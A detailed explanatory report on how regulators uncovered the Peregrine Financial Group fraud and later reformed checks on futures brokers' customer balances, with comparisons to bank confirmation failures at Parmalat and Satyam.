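NFA began its examination of Peregrine in mid-June 2012. During the audit, it told the firm's staff that it was changing to electronic confirmation. NFA had entered the necessary data by the first week of July, and it told the staff that Peregrine had to authorize its own participation.

Meanwhile, Peregrine continued to make false reports. On about June 29, it reported roughly $400 million in segregated funds, including more than $225 million supposedly at U.S. Bank. These figures come from NFA's notice of emergency action, reproduced in *NFA publishes MRA action against PFG* (Greenberg, 2012).

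Wasendorf gave the authorization on Sunday, July 8. The next morning he attempted suicide outside the firm's headquarters in Cedar Falls, leaving the signed confession, but survived.

Peregrine told the CFTC and NFA about the attempt that day. NFA immediately joined a conference call with the firm's staff and directed them to go to the bank and bring the manager onto the call. The manager said the account had held about $5 million at the close on Friday, July 6. Peregrine had reported about $380 million in segregated funds for that day, just over half of it at U.S. Bank.

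NFA then asked about the dates covered by its two most recent paper confirmations, and the manager said those balances were also inflated. Timmerman had already told NFA that the balance for the 2011 audit was inflated.

NFA relied on Peregrine's employees to fetch the manager, so the call was not quite a direct channel. In principle, the employees could have put anyone on the line. But Wasendorf was no longer in a position to arrange that, and nobody protecting the firm would have invented a balance as low as $5 million. Consent was also no longer an obstacle, because the employees were acting for the firm when they asked the bank to speak.

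NFA froze Peregrine the same day. Its order barred the firm from taking new customers, from trading except to close customers' existing positions, and from paying out any money without NFA's approval, so customers could not withdraw what was left. Peregrine said publicly that evening that it was investigating "some account irregularities," according to the Los Angeles Times' *MF Global deja vu*. Eight months earlier, after MF Global failed, Peregrine's president, Russell Wasendorf Jr., had written to customers that the firm kept extra money in their accounts to protect them.

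That night, the larger broker that cleared Peregrine's trades demanded more margin. Peregrine did not pay, and the clearing broker began closing positions. On Tuesday, July 10, the CFTC sued Peregrine and Wasendorf in federal court in Illinois, and the firm filed for bankruptcy. Roth told the Senate committee that about 98 percent of customers' futures positions had been liquidated by then. A customer who had used futures to protect the price of a crop lost that protection as well as access to his cash.

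Federal agents arrested Wasendorf on July 13. He pleaded guilty on September 17, according to Investment Executive's report on the U.S. attorney's announcement. Fox's slides give the date as October 3, but the prosecutors' date is more reliable.

Chief Judge Linda Reade sentenced Wasendorf on January 31, 2013, to the maximum term of fifty years, followed by three years of supervised release. She ordered him to forfeit $100 million and pay $215.5 million in restitution. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Iowa, had announced the hearing date in *Information For Victims Regarding The Sentencing Of Russell Wasendorf, Sr*, and Radio Iowa's *PFG founder sentenced to 50 years in prison* (2013) reported the result the same day.

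### Did electronic confirmation catch the fraud?

Several accounts credit the new system with exposing the fraud. Roth said in August 2012 that electronic confirmation had "ultimately uncovered this fraud," according to *Peregrine case is isolated event* (2012). The BRG review, as RCM Alternatives quotes it, said that NFA's use of the service "resulted in the discovery of the fraud." Banking Exchange's *Confirmations confirmed* reported that the fraud came to light within 24 hours of the regulators' requirement to use the service. That can't be right, because NFA had told Peregrine about the change during an examination that began in mid-June. The 24 hours ran from Wasendorf's authorization.

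The official accounts put the suicide attempt first. In announcing its lawsuit, CFTC (2012) said that NFA's staff received information about possible falsified bank records after the attempt. In its emergency notice, NFA said that it received such information on July 9 and then made an inquiry with U.S. Bank. In testimony three weeks later, Roth described the inquiry as the telephone call with the manager. None of these accounts mentions a reply through Confirmation.com.

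According to Fox's slides, within 24 hours of the authorization NFA began receiving confirmations through the service, which showed about $6 million in the account at the end of 2011. The balances below come from Fox, Roth and NFA's notice.

| Date of balance | Peregrine's figure | True balance | How NFA learned the true balance in July 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | About $207 million | Under $10 million | Inquiry with the bank, July 9 |
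| March 2011 | About $218 million | Under $10 million | Inquiry with the bank, July 9 |
| December 31, 2011 | About $220 million | About $6 million | Electronic confirmation, according to Fox |
| July 6, 2012 | Just over half of $380 million | About $5 million | Telephone call with the manager, July 9 |

The $5 million and $6 million figures are balances for different dates, so they don't conflict. Fox's number also fits the bank's records, which showed about $7.6 million in August 2011. There is no good reason to doubt that the electronic reply existed.

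The electronic confirmation probably did not come first, however. Wasendorf signed on a Sunday, when a bank is unlikely to have had staff answering audit requests. Fox Business' *Wasendorf Forged Bank Docs for Years to Cover Up Missing Funds*, a Reuters story, puts the suicide attempt on Monday morning. Unless someone at U.S. Bank answered very early that day, NFA already had reason to suspect the records when the confirmation arrived. Fox gives no hour for the confirmation, so the exact order remains uncertain, but NFA's president, under his own name, described the telephone call as the discovery.

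The prospect of a confirmation had a larger effect. According to Fortune, Fox believed that Wasendorf knew his fraud was over when he agreed to the process. The person who spoke to Reuters said that signing would quickly have led regulators to the missing money. Wasendorf had kept questions from reaching the bank for years, and he tried to kill himself the day after he agreed to the confirmation. farmdoc daily (2016), a University of Illinois publication, likewise attributes the suicide attempt and the collapse to NFA's switch.

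Peregrine also faced other growing pressures. It had about $5 million left in an account that was supposed to hold some $200 million, so a run of large withdrawals could have exposed the shortfall without any auditor. In February 2012, NFA had also charged the firm with failing to supervise some of the smaller brokers that brought it business, and Peregrine paid a $700,000 fine. These pressures help explain why the fraud could not have lasted much longer, but they explain much less well why it ended on July 9.

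The most accurate claim for the system is therefore a narrow one by NFA's chairman, Chris Hehmeyer, who said, according to RCM Alternatives, that NFA's insistence on a signed authorization had stopped the fraud. He credited the demand for access, so his claim does not depend on when the bank replied.

If Wasendorf had signed the form and gone to work as usual, the bank's answer would very probably still have been enough to expose the fraud. NFA would have had a reply from an authenticated banker showing a gap of about $214 million on the date of Peregrine's certified annual accounts. But in May 2011 NFA had received a genuine reply showing a gap almost as large, and its staff had accepted an excuse. The new system made a false correction much harder to pass off, but someone at NFA still had to compare the bank's figure with Peregrine's and act on the difference.

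### How long Wasendorf resisted

According to Fox's slides, Wasendorf "adamantly resisted" authorization for months. Roth testified that NFA told Peregrine's staff about the change during an examination that began in mid-June, and that Wasendorf returned the authorization a week after receiving it, which would leave much less time for resistance. Fortune, which interviewed Fox, wrote that NFA pressed Wasendorf forcefully in the weeks before his suicide attempt.

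Both versions could be partly true. If NFA notified all brokers soon after MF Global's failure, Wasendorf may have objected to the general change for months and then delayed the specific form for a week. Each speaker also had something to gain from their own version. Fox's product looks more formidable if Wasendorf fought it for months, and NFA has less need to explain why it let a broker hold out if the delay was short.

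The Reuters source supports the account of resistance but does not say how long it lasted, and adds that NFA had begun "getting suspicious" because of it. Roth's testimony does not mention any suspicion before July 9. If NFA was suspicious, it could have asked Peregrine's staff in June to put the bank manager on the telephone, as it did in July.

NFA may have had an even earlier reason to call. According to Fox's slides, a client wrote to NFA and the CFTC in 2004 about misuse of customers' money, and in 2009 an anonymous tipster asked NFA to check whether Peregrine's bank account information was accurate. This contradicts NFA's summary of the BRG review, which reported no customer complaints or whistleblowers. The slides do not identify the documents behind either claim, so the conflict is hard to resolve. A tip like the one in 2009 would considerably weaken NFA's claim to credit, because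 an examiner could have checked it without new technology by calling the bank at an independently found telephone number.

### The check of the other brokers

Peregrine's collapse left regulators with an urgent problem because other brokers' files contained the same sort of paper confirmation. After MF Global failed, the CFTC had led a review of 70 futures brokers with NFA and CME, according to InvestmentNews. The reviewers had not detected Peregrine's false balance.

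On July 17, a committee of the industry's self-regulators unanimously agreed to begin electronically confirming the segregated bank accounts of all futures brokers, as CME Group's *Futures Industry SRO Committee Announces Additional Initiatives* records. Roth told senators on August 1 that NFA expected to finish confirming its own members' accounts within about a week. He said the confirmations should help ensure that "another Peregrine is not lurking in the industry."

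According to *Peregrine case is isolated event*, NFA also verified the address of every bank that held segregated customer money directly with that bank. This closed the gap that Wasendorf had used, and NFA could have done it at any time with a telephone and a directory. As the story's title indicates, the check found no other case like Peregrine.

The result is reassuring about bank accounts, but the same story says that NFA checked only those, and not other places where brokers kept customers' money, such as money market accounts. A broker's daily report adds all its holdings together, so a false amount in a money market account hides a shortfall as well as a false bank balance. Asking banks also could not reveal that a broker had understated what it owed its customers. NFA's check was good evidence that no other broker was repeating Wasendorf's method on a similar scale, but weaker evidence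 that every customer's money was there.

Electronic confirmation also checked balances at only one point in time. A broker whose balances were correct in August could take money in September, and NFA would not find out until it asked again. At the October meeting recorded in the CFTC's *Technical Advisory Committee Meeting* (2012), Hehmeyer said NFA's staff could use Confirmation.com to go in "manually" and confirm balances. Bryan Durkin, CME's chief operating officer, said the audit teams had found "certain shortcomings" in the service because they needed something more automated. A person could send each request and read each reply for an annual confirmation, but NFA and CME now wanted to compare every broker's balances every day.

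## The daily balance feed and the regulator's own login, 2012 to 2025

After Peregrine collapsed, US regulators set up two ways to get customer balances directly from a broker's depositories. The first was the daily balance feed, in which every depository sends NFA or CME the balances of the broker's customer accounts each business day, and software compares them with the broker's daily segregation report. The second was read-only access, a login that let CFTC staff see an account's balance and transactions but not move money. NFA and CME started the feed in February 2013. The CFTC adopted the login requirement that November and abolished it in February 2025, having found no regulatory need to use the login during those years.

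MF Global's failure in October 2011 had already started the reform. By the spring of 2012, the CFTC had restricted how brokers could invest customers' money and held public meetings on how to protect it.

### How the daily feed works

The comparison needs one figure from the broker and one from the depository. Brokers were already filing their figures daily when Peregrine failed. NFA's main rule on daily filing dates from July 2012, but CME Group's *Daily Segregated, Secured 30.7 and Sequestered Statements* (2012), a notice dated May 24, had already told brokers that CME and NFA required the statements by noon on the next business day. Prompt filing did not help regulators detect a false report.

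The July rule also required a broker's senior management to approve any withdrawal of a quarter or more of the firm's excess that was not for its customers' benefit, and required the firm to notify NFA. The approval requirement would have done little to stop Wasendorf, because he could have given the approval himself.

The new rules added a balance figure reported by the depository. NFA's board adopted its rule in August 2012, and CME adopted a similar one. NFA Financial Requirements section 4 requires each broker to instruct its depositories to report the balances in its customer accounts (NFA 2016). Under CME Rule 971.C, as the CFTC summarizes it, an account does not qualify as segregated unless the broker gives CME access to the account information and the depository allows this.

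Both rules prevent a broker from delaying as Wasendorf did in 2012, when he kept NFA's authorization form for a week. According to FindKnowDo's *NFA Notice to Members* (2013), a depository that does not follow the instruction to report is not an acceptable place for customers' money. A broker whose bank refuses must therefore move the money elsewhere. The instruction covers every business day, so the broker cannot delay the balance for a particular date.

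NFA and CME introduced the feed in stages. Banks and trust companies had to report cash and securities from February 15, 2013, according to National Law Review. In September, NFA and CME extended the requirement to clearinghouses and the larger brokers that hold money for smaller ones. FindKnowDo gives the start date as September 6, while National Law Review's *National Futures Association (NFA) Issues Notice Regarding Segregated Account Balance* (2013) gives September 4. Each smaller broker first had to sign a letter authorizing the larger one to send its balances to the regulators.

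These later stages mattered because much of the customers' money is not cash in a bank. A February statement from NinjaTrader (2026) shows $420.1 million held for customers on US exchanges. Only $131.1 million of it was cash in banks, so a feed that covered only bank cash would have checked less than a third of the total. Another $267.0 million was in securities deposited with banks, and $22.0 million in cash and securities was with other brokers.

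NFA later extended the feed to dealers who trade foreign currency with retail customers. According to Finance Magnates, CME collected those balances over SWIFT, the messaging network banks use, and NFA built its own reporting system for depositories without access to it. Zwirb (2015) reported in *NFA Enters Second Phase Implementation of FDM Forex Customer Liability Reporting Requirements* that the last group of depositories would join at the end of August 2015.

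Once the feed is running, balances reach the regulators directly, without the broker handling the request or the reply. The feed is most vulnerable when a new depository joins. The broker chooses the depository and tells the regulators about it, so NFA and CME have to confirm for themselves that the institution exists and that the connection leads to it. If they accepted a connection that the broker had set up for an imaginary bank, they would receive a false balance every day that always matched the broker's report. Impersonating a bank on SWIFT is much harder than renting a post office box, but checking a new depository's identity still matters as much as checking the address on a letter did.

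### The company that first collected the balances

At first NFA and CME hired AlphaMetrix360, a Chicago company that did administrative work for hedge funds, to collect the balances from the depositories and pass them on. Finberg (2013), in *NFA Ousts AlphaMetrix 360 Due to Financial Woes, Monitoring System in Question*, quotes a letter in which NFA said the system covered more than 2,000 bank accounts a day. The banks sent out the balances, and NFA had no login to view the accounts itself, although the article describes the arrangement as read-only access.

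By October 2013, AlphaMetrix360's parent group was short of money. It told clients it was trying to improve its short-term cash flow, and dismissed its chief financial officer. NFA told brokers that from October 29 the depositories would report directly to CME. In its letter, NFA did not mention the group's troubles but explained that it and CME had been developing their own systems since the launch.

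On November 4, six days after the change, the CFTC sued an affiliate, AlphaMetrix, LLC (CFTC, 2013). The company ran commodity pools, which are funds that trade futures with their investors' money. According to the complaint, it ran about 90 pools with about $700 million in assets (CFTC, 2013).

The charge against AlphaMetrix resembled the Peregrine case. AlphaMetrix owed some investors at least $2.8 million in rebates, which it should have reinvested in the pools. According to CFTC (2014), it sent the money to its parent company instead, while the investors' account statements showed the rebates as reinvested. A court order of December 16, 2014, required AlphaMetrix to pay $2.8 million in restitution and an equal penalty (CFTC, 2014).

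The CFTC sued AlphaMetrix, LLC and named its parent as the recipient of the money. AlphaMetrix360 was not a party, and the charges concerned rebates rather than bank balances, so the case is not evidence that anyone tampered with the feed. But for more than eight months the bank figures had passed through a company whose affiliate was giving, or had given, its own investors false statements. A dishonest collector working with a broker could have replaced a bank's figure with the broker's, and the software would have found no difference. Preventing brokers from handling the bank's figures is therefore not enough if nobody checks the company that collects them.

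The depositories now report to CME instead of to the outside company, and CME passes NFA the balances of the brokers that NFA supervises. This leaves fewer places where someone could alter a figure, although NFA depends on CME to collect it correctly.

### A week of comparisons, worked through

The software raises an alert when the broker's and the depositories' figures differ by more than a set threshold. According to the CFTC, staff at NFA or CME then analyze the difference, contact the broker to clarify or correct it, and record the outcome.

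The example below uses an invented threshold of $1 million and an invented broker that owes its customers $100 million. The broker reports holding $110 million, with $75 million in two banks and $35 million at another broker. The other broker's balance agrees with the report all week, so the table leaves it out. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars at the close of business.

| Day | Cash in banks, as the broker reports it | Bank A's balance | Bank B's balance | Difference | Alert |
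|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 75.0 | 30.0 | 44.9 | 0.1 | No |
| Tuesday | 75.0 | 24.0 | 45.0 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Wednesday | 75.0 | 24.0 | 51.0 | 0.0 | No |
| Thursday | 75.0 | 24.0 | 31.0 | 20.0 | Yes |
| Friday | 75.0 | 24.0 | 31.0 | 20.0 | Yes |

On Monday, the broker has recorded a customer's check for $100,000 that Bank B has not credited yet. The difference is below the threshold, and it disappears the next day.

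Late on Tuesday, the broker wires $6 million from Bank A to Bank B. Bank A deducts the money by the close, but Bank B will not credit it until Wednesday morning. The broker's total stays the same because the money has only moved between customer accounts at the two banks. An examiner can confirm that the alert is a false alarm by asking Bank A for its record of the wire and waiting for Bank B's next balance, which rises by exactly $6 million.

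On Thursday, the owner wires $20 million from Bank B to a company he owns and leaves the broker's report unchanged. The two banks now hold $55 million and the other broker holds $35 million, for a total of $90 million. Customers are therefore $10 million short, but the report still shows an excess of $10 million.

Thursday's alert differs from Tuesday's only in size, and the owner can offer the same explanation. He can say that $20 million is on its way from Bank A to Bank B. The examiner can check this against Bank A's balance, which would have dropped from $24 million to $4 million if the money had left, but is still $24 million. A genuine wire would normally have arrived by Friday, and the difference that day is still $20 million.

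If the staff had asked only the broker, its owner could have sent them a forged wire receipt, just as Wasendorf sent NFA a "corrected" confirmation in May 2011. The CFTC's account of the follow-up mentions contact with the broker but not with the bank. NFA's staff have the right to call the bank too, and may well do so. They need to call the bank whenever the broker's explanation would clear the alert.

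If the software raises an alert only when the difference is greater than *t*, an owner can also falsify the balance by up to *t* without setting it off. Lowering *t* reduces the amount he can hide but produces more false alarms from ordinary checks and wires. Tracking how long a difference lasts would help. Money in transit arrives within a day or so, so a $900,000 difference that persists for two weeks is suspicious even if the threshold is $1 million.

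An owner who wants to take more could borrow money each afternoon, deposit it before the close and repay it the next morning. He needs such a loan only once to pass an annual confirmation, but he needs it every night to get past the feed, and the lender may start asking why. The feed does not check what the broker owes its customers, so he could also understate that amount.

Any sensible threshold would have produced an alert for Peregrine on the first day, because the firm's report for July 6, 2012, overstated the balance at U.S. Bank by nearly $200 million.

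### The acknowledgment letter after 2013

The CFTC's rule of November 2013 required a standard acknowledgment letter for every customer account. The letter set out the depository's duties in terms that neither the broker nor the depository could change. Brokers had previously negotiated each letter with each depository.

The most valuable term for anyone checking a balance requires the depository to reply "promptly and directly" when designated CFTC staff or the broker's self-regulator ask it to confirm a balance or give any other information about the account. It must do so "without further notice to or consent from" the broker, which gives its authorization in the letter itself. Under the new letter, U.S. Bank would have had to answer a regulator despite Wasendorf's instruction not to confirm the 1845 account.

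The depository also agrees that the CFTC and the self-regulator may examine the account at any reasonable time. It may check the identity and authority of whoever is asking. The CFTC promised to publish an up-to-date list of the officials who could make requests, which lets a bank employee independently check a caller's name.

The letter also repeats the ban on using customers' money to cover the broker's debts. Several commenters wanted an exception for short overdrafts. FCStone, a futures broker, explained that the clearinghouse drew margin from a broker's account at nine in the morning, before customers had wired the money they owed, and that banks covered the gap for a few hours. It warned that smaller brokers might not survive without this credit. The CFTC refused the exception because if a customer failed to pay and the broker then went bankrupt, the bank would recover its loan from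 other customers' money.

The CFTC also had to decide when a bank should question a withdrawal. Its first draft let a bank presume that withdrawals were lawful unless it knew, or could reasonably have known, of a violation. Banks objected that this would require an undefined amount of investigation, and the CFTC removed the "could reasonably have known" standard from the final letter. A bank now loses the presumption if, in the ordinary course of its business, it has notice or actual knowledge of a "potential violation" of the segregation rules.

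This concession was limited. The CFTC repeated its long-held position that a bank is liable for an improper transfer if it knew or should have known it was improper, regardless of what the letter lets the bank presume. A bank has no duty to police the broker, but the CFTC expects it to report a suspicion immediately. A banker who watched a broker's owner pay off his personal loan with money from a customer account would have a strong reason to report it.

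The rule also made it harder to forge the letter itself, as Wasendorf appears to have done. The depository must send its own copy to the CFTC and the self-regulator within three business days of the account's opening, and the broker must also file a copy with the CFTC. Regulators can therefore detect a forged letter if they notice that the depository never sent its copy.

The CFTC, however, relied on the broker to make sure that the signature on the letter was authentic. It suggested that the broker ask the depository for a list of people authorized to sign. This helps an honest broker avoid a mistake but does not stop a broker from forging the signature.

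The standard letter gives regulators a clear right to an answer, but the employee who takes the call has to know about that right. U.S. Bank's loan staff had never reviewed the acknowledgment letters that the bank had signed.

### The login and the objections to it

The CFTC had first proposed a login that would work 24 hours a day for its own staff and for the self-regulators. Eight comment letters addressed the plan, and many of the objections were practical. A group of depository banks pointed out that banks shut down online access during routine maintenance. FCStone warned that time differences would make round-the-clock access difficult for foreign firms. The law firm Schwartz & Ballen noted that the customer, not the bank, ordinarily gives someone else access to an account.

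Schwartz & Ballen also questioned whether the login would work as intended. The CFTC wanted to detect differences between brokers' reports and bank balances quickly, but banks usually post the day's credits and debits after the close of business, so an official who logged in during the afternoon might see an incomplete balance. This objection is sound for same-day checks, but it doesn't apply when an official looks up the previous day's closing balance, which is the figure the broker's report is supposed to match.

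Eurex, the European derivatives exchange, expected "strong resistance" from foreign depositories and doubted that they could legally sign the standard letter. The CFTC replied that such comments gave no specific examples and that no foreign depository had written to complain. It offered to consider exceptions case by case.

NFA asked the CFTC to drop the login altogether because NFA and CME had already chosen an automated feed. The CFTC kept it for its own staff, "with the goal of achieving the highest degree of customer protection." It removed the requirement for self-regulators, which planned to rely on the feed. It also exempted accounts held by clearinghouses. Those accounts combine money from many brokers' customers, so their balances could not show which broker's report was wrong.

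The CFTC planned to log in only when staff could not get information another way, rather than every day. CME and NFA would send it the depositories' balances, brokers would file their daily reports with it, and it could ask the bank for anything these did not contain.

The CFTC also dropped a proposed requirement that depositories release or transfer customers' money immediately on its instruction, so the login only let it view accounts. Banks had feared liability for even a short delay and wanted time to verify such an order. The CFTC concluded that its staff would already be in regular contact with the broker, the self-regulator and the banks in an emergency.

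The CFTC estimated that a new letter would cost between $1,300 and $4,200 for each depository, and up to $82,000 for a firm with many depositories. If a bank refused to sign, moving the accounts could take three to six months and cost between $50,000 and $102,000. The CFTC had too little data to estimate the cost of the login, and none of the commenters supplied any. FCStone predicted that customers would ultimately pay for the letters, but the CFTC answered that it could not forecast who would pay.

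### How the login ended

The CFTC announced on December 17, 2024, that it had approved a rule removing the requirement (CFTC, 2024). The rule appeared in the Federal Register on January 22, 2025, and took effect on February 21. Most of the rule concerned the investments that brokers may make with customers' money.

The CFTC said that keeping the logins working had become a heavy burden. In March 2023, brokers had more than 3,600 active customer accounts at about 200 institutions, including banks, clearinghouses and other brokers. Staff had to keep a current record of user names and passwords, which many institutions wanted changed regularly, and they lost access if nobody updated them. Some institutions also required key fobs or other physical devices, which the CFTC had to store. Staff had to learn each institution's system and work with its technicians to avoid being locked out by the security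 features.

Some foreign depositories could not provide a login and offered to email a statement at the end of the day. Eurex had been right to expect difficulty abroad, though the CFTC described the obstacle as a lack of infrastructure rather than foreign law.

In more than ten years, CFTC staff had never had a "regulatory need" even to try using the access. The CFTC concluded that the feed provided adequate information and could detect discrepancies in time. It added that removing the login would end the risk of someone stealing the stored credentials. It also hoped that lower costs would make depositories more willing to accept customers' money, which might help new brokers enter the market.

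Only two organizations commented on the removal, and both supported it. NFA wrote that the login provided no meaningful additional protection because the feed already compared the balances every day. Eurex agreed that the feed was effective and thought the login caused substantial difficulty with no corresponding benefit. NFA knows firsthand how well the feed works, but it was vouching for a system it runs with CME, and it had opposed the login from the start.

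The burden is a convincing reason to remove the login. The lack of use is a weaker reason, because the CFTC had set up the login as a backup, and a backup can be worth having even if it goes unused for years. The CFTC also wrote that practical problems prevented staff from using the access as intended. If so, the backup might have failed when someone needed it, which is a reason to either repair or remove it.

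The feed's results would be a better test of whether it is enough. In its explanation, the CFTC did not say how many alerts the feed had produced, how many were false alarms or whether any had exposed a real shortfall. The explanation also gives no dollar estimate of what depositories or the agency would save.

### The case for an independent second route

The CFTC acknowledged that the removal meant losing "ongoing, instantaneous access" to the accounts. No commenter argued for keeping this access, but Peregrine's history is a reasonable argument for doing so.

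With the feed, the CFTC still gets the depositories' figures from the self-regulators, as it did when Peregrine was operating. Because brokers also file their daily reports with the CFTC, its staff can repeat the comparison and catch an alert that NFA or CME has overlooked. But if CME attributes a balance to the wrong account, or accepts a false connection from a broker, the CFTC will receive the same error, which a login supplied by the bank would have avoided.

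The login would also have shown individual transactions, while the feed carries end-of-day balances. The transactions in the 1845 account were at least as revealing as the balance, since they included payments of customers' money to Wasendorf's construction company.

The CFTC can still get account information directly from the depository, without the feed or a password. The rule kept the depository's duty to answer the CFTC's questions promptly and directly and to let it examine the accounts. The broker's self-regulator has the same rights. The depository's answers can include transactions as well as balances, and the broker cannot refuse to allow them.

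Unlike a login, a question has to be answered by a bank employee, which takes longer, and the employee may tell the client about it, as Wasendorf had asked U.S. Bank's staff to do. Under the letter, the bank does not have to notify the broker, but that wording does not forbid it from doing so. With a login, the CFTC could have checked the balance without alerting anyone at the branch.

On balance, giving up the login seems reasonable, as long as the CFTC uses its right to ask banks for balances. Each quarter, it could choose some accounts, contact the banks using details it found independently, and compare their answers with the feed. If 5 percent of the feed's balances were wrong, a random sample of 100 accounts would have a more than 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. But the sample would probably miss a single dishonest broker. With 3,600 accounts, it would have less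 than a 3 percent chance of including one particular false account, so the CFTC would also need to check brokers that had given it reason for doubt, as Peregrine did in 1999.

The 2025 rule left the rest of the system in place. Brokers must still obtain acknowledgment letters and file daily segregation reports. Twice a month, they must also give the CFTC and their self-regulator a list of their depositories and the investments they hold with customers' money. Brokers did not have to replace letters signed before the change, so an older letter can still contain the bank's promise of a login that the CFTC no longer requires. In October 2025, the futures industry's trade association still described self-regulators as responsible for monitoring and examining brokers (FIA, 2025).

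## Bank confirmations at other companies and the audit standard of 2025

US regulators now compare futures brokers' reports with bank records every day, but most companies have no such check. Their investors and lenders rely on an annual audit, in which an accountant asks the bank for the company's balance, as Peregrine's accountant meant to do.

Four failures outside the futures industry show how asking that question can go wrong, and what can't be learned from the answer. Auditors of Parmalat, an Italian food company, relied on a forged reply about an account that did not exist. At Satyam, an Indian software company, the auditors let the client send the requests and then explained away true replies from the banks. Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to have money in trustee accounts at banks that later said the documents were false. When Synapse, an American company that connected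 finance apps to banks, went bankrupt, the accounts and the money in them were real, but nobody could match the money to the sums owed to customers.

### Parmalat's account at Bank of America

Parmalat, then Italy's largest food company, owned a Cayman Islands subsidiary called Bonlat Financing Corporation. Bonlat claimed to have €3.95 billion of cash and securities at Bank of America in New York at the end of 2002. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, alleged that neither the account nor the assets existed. Bonlat's auditors had certified its 2002 financial statements on the basis of a forged bank confirmation.

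CFO's *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?* reports that the forgery was dated March 6, 2003. On December 17, Bonlat's auditor, Grant Thornton, asked Bank of America about the account, and the bank's New York branch replied the same day that Bonlat had no account there. Parmalat then admitted to a shortfall of $4.9 billion and filed for bankruptcy before the end of the year. If a question had reached the real bank in March, the auditor could have learned nine months earlier that the account did not exist.

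Wasendorf inflated the balance of an account that existed, so any banker who looked it up would have seen a lower balance. If an account has never existed, the bank may assume that the auditor's letter is a mistake and ignore it. The auditor therefore has to follow up when a bank does not reply, because the missing reply may be the only sign that the account does not exist.

Parmalat's nonexistent cash also made it easier to hide debts. The SEC alleged that the company told investors it had used "excess cash balances" to buy back €2.9 billion of its own debt securities, when those securities were still outstanding. Anyone who believed the cash existed had little reason to doubt the buyback. Bank of America could have said that the cash was missing, but it could not have listed all of Parmalat's creditors.

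The Bonlat account made up less than a third of Parmalat's false assets, but a truthful answer about it was enough to bring the company down. Judge Lewis Kaplan, who dismissed three lawsuits against Bank of America and Grant Thornton, said that Parmalat had understated its debt by nearly $10 billion and overstated its assets by more than $16 billion, according to Courthouse News' *Parmalat Suits Against BofA, Auditor Dismissed*. Parmalat settled the SEC's lawsuit in July 2004 by accepting a permanent injunction and corporate undertakings (SEC, 2004).

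### Satyam's auditors and the two sets of letters

Satyam Computer Services was an Indian software services company whose shares also traded in New York. On January 7, 2009, its chairman, Ramalinga Raju, confessed to fraud in an email to the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator. He wrote that ₹5,040 crore of the ₹5,361 crore in cash and bank balances on Satyam's books at the end of September 2008 did not exist. A crore is ten million, so the missing amount was about 50 billion rupees, or roughly $1 billion.

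The false cash came from false profits. In the quarter that ended that September, Satyam reported revenue of ₹2,700 crore when the true figure was ₹2,112 crore, and it added the difference of ₹588 crore to its reported cash. SEBI's *In the Matter of Price Waterhouse and Ors* describes an investigation that counted 7,561 fake invoices. A company that invents a sale must also show the payment as either received or still owed. Satyam mostly pretended that customers had paid, so years of invented profit accumulated in the bank balances it reported.

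Firms in PwC's Indian network audited Satyam from 2000. They tested its current accounts mainly by comparing its books with its bank statements and checking the reconciliation between them. SEBI pointed out that Satyam had supplied every document they used. Peregrine's accounting department had the same problem when it reconciled its ledger to Wasendorf's forged statements.

The New York branch of Bank of Baroda supposedly held about three quarters of the money in Satyam's current accounts. The branch told SEBI that it had never received a confirmation request from the auditors. A Satyam representative in the United States wrote to the branch instead and forwarded the replies to colleagues in India. The auditors had confirmations for only 12 of the 34 quarters they examined, and SEBI concluded that these were photocopies of supposed emails. The auditors did write directly to some banks where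 Satyam had little or no money.

One of the auditors, Srinivas Talluri, disputed that the New York confirmations were forgeries. He submitted a handwriting expert's report to show that their figures and signatures matched those on letters SEBI had obtained from the branch. SEBI did not decide whether the confirmations were forged, because it held that the auditors should have asked the bank themselves either way. The answer matters for judging the remedy, because a direct channel would not have corrected a false figure that came from someone inside the bank.

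The auditors had better evidence about Satyam's fixed deposits, money placed with a bank for a set period. Satyam's books showed ₹3,318 crore of these deposits at five banks, and SEBI's investigators alleged that all but about ₹10 crore was fictitious. To confirm the deposits, an audit manager signed a request on the audit firm's letterhead, and Satyam sent it to the bank with its own covering letter.

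Two sets of replies reached the auditors. SEBI alleged that the letters sent directly to the auditors used the format they had requested and gave the true balances, while those that came through Satyam gave a single total for each bank and matched the company's books. All five banks later told SEBI that they had not sent the letters Satyam handed over.

The table compares Satyam's figures with the true ones. The rupee amounts come from SEBI, and the dollar amounts from TaxGuru's repost of a New York Times report on the SEC's findings.

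| Bank and date | Satyam's figure | True or bank-confirmed figure | Did the auditors have the bank's figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNP Paribas, March 2007 | $108.6 million | $11.2 million | Yes |
| Citibank, March 2008 | $152.9 million | $330,172 | Yes |
| BNP Paribas, September 2008 | ₹476.64 crore | ₹8.64 crore | Yes |
| Bank of Baroda, New York, September 2008 | ₹1,782.60 crore | ₹50.72 crore | No |

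The auditors denied that they had ignored the banks' own letters. They said they had thought the two letters from each bank covered deposits at two branches, so they had added the amounts. For September 2008, BNP Paribas confirmed ₹8.64 crore directly, and the letter that came through Satyam showed ₹468 crore. The sum, ₹476.64 crore, matched the books exactly.

This addition made contradictory evidence appear to support the books. If the books show *B* and the bank truthfully confirms *T*, a forger who knows both figures can supply a letter for *B* − *T*, so the total will always match the books. The auditors could have tested their theory by asking each bank for the total of Satyam's deposits across all the bank's branches.

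SEBI found the theory implausible. The auditors had never received letters directly from more than one branch of the same bank, and nothing in the letters from Satyam showed that they covered only part of the balance. Satyam's books listed more than 20 deposits at each bank, yet the letters gave no account numbers, although the auditors had asked for them. A letter supposedly from ICICI, another of the banks, did not name Satyam.

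The auditors also cited Satyam's reputation for good corporate governance in their defense. A member of the audit team testified that they had asked the company why some direct confirmations were missing but had not followed up. According to the New York Times report, a partner at another PwC firm warned the team during the 2008 audit that its confirmation procedures appeared seriously deficient. The SEC concluded that the team could have uncovered the fraud that summer if it had acted on his warning.

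Audit teams throughout the Indian network "routinely relinquished control" of cash confirmations to their clients, according to the SEC (2011). The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB, 2011) found that the Satyam auditors had broken both its standard and their own audit plan. Five firms settled with the two regulators for a total of $7.5 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the findings.

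SEBI went further and accused the auditors of complicity. In January 2018 it banned Price Waterhouse from auditing listed Indian companies for two years. An appeals tribunal overturned the ban in September 2019. Bar and Bench reported that the tribunal saw no evidence of collusion and held that recklessness and carelessness did not prove intent. SEBI appealed to India's Supreme Court, according to Business Standard. The ruling weakens the charge that the auditors helped Raju, but it does not show that their procedure was safe.

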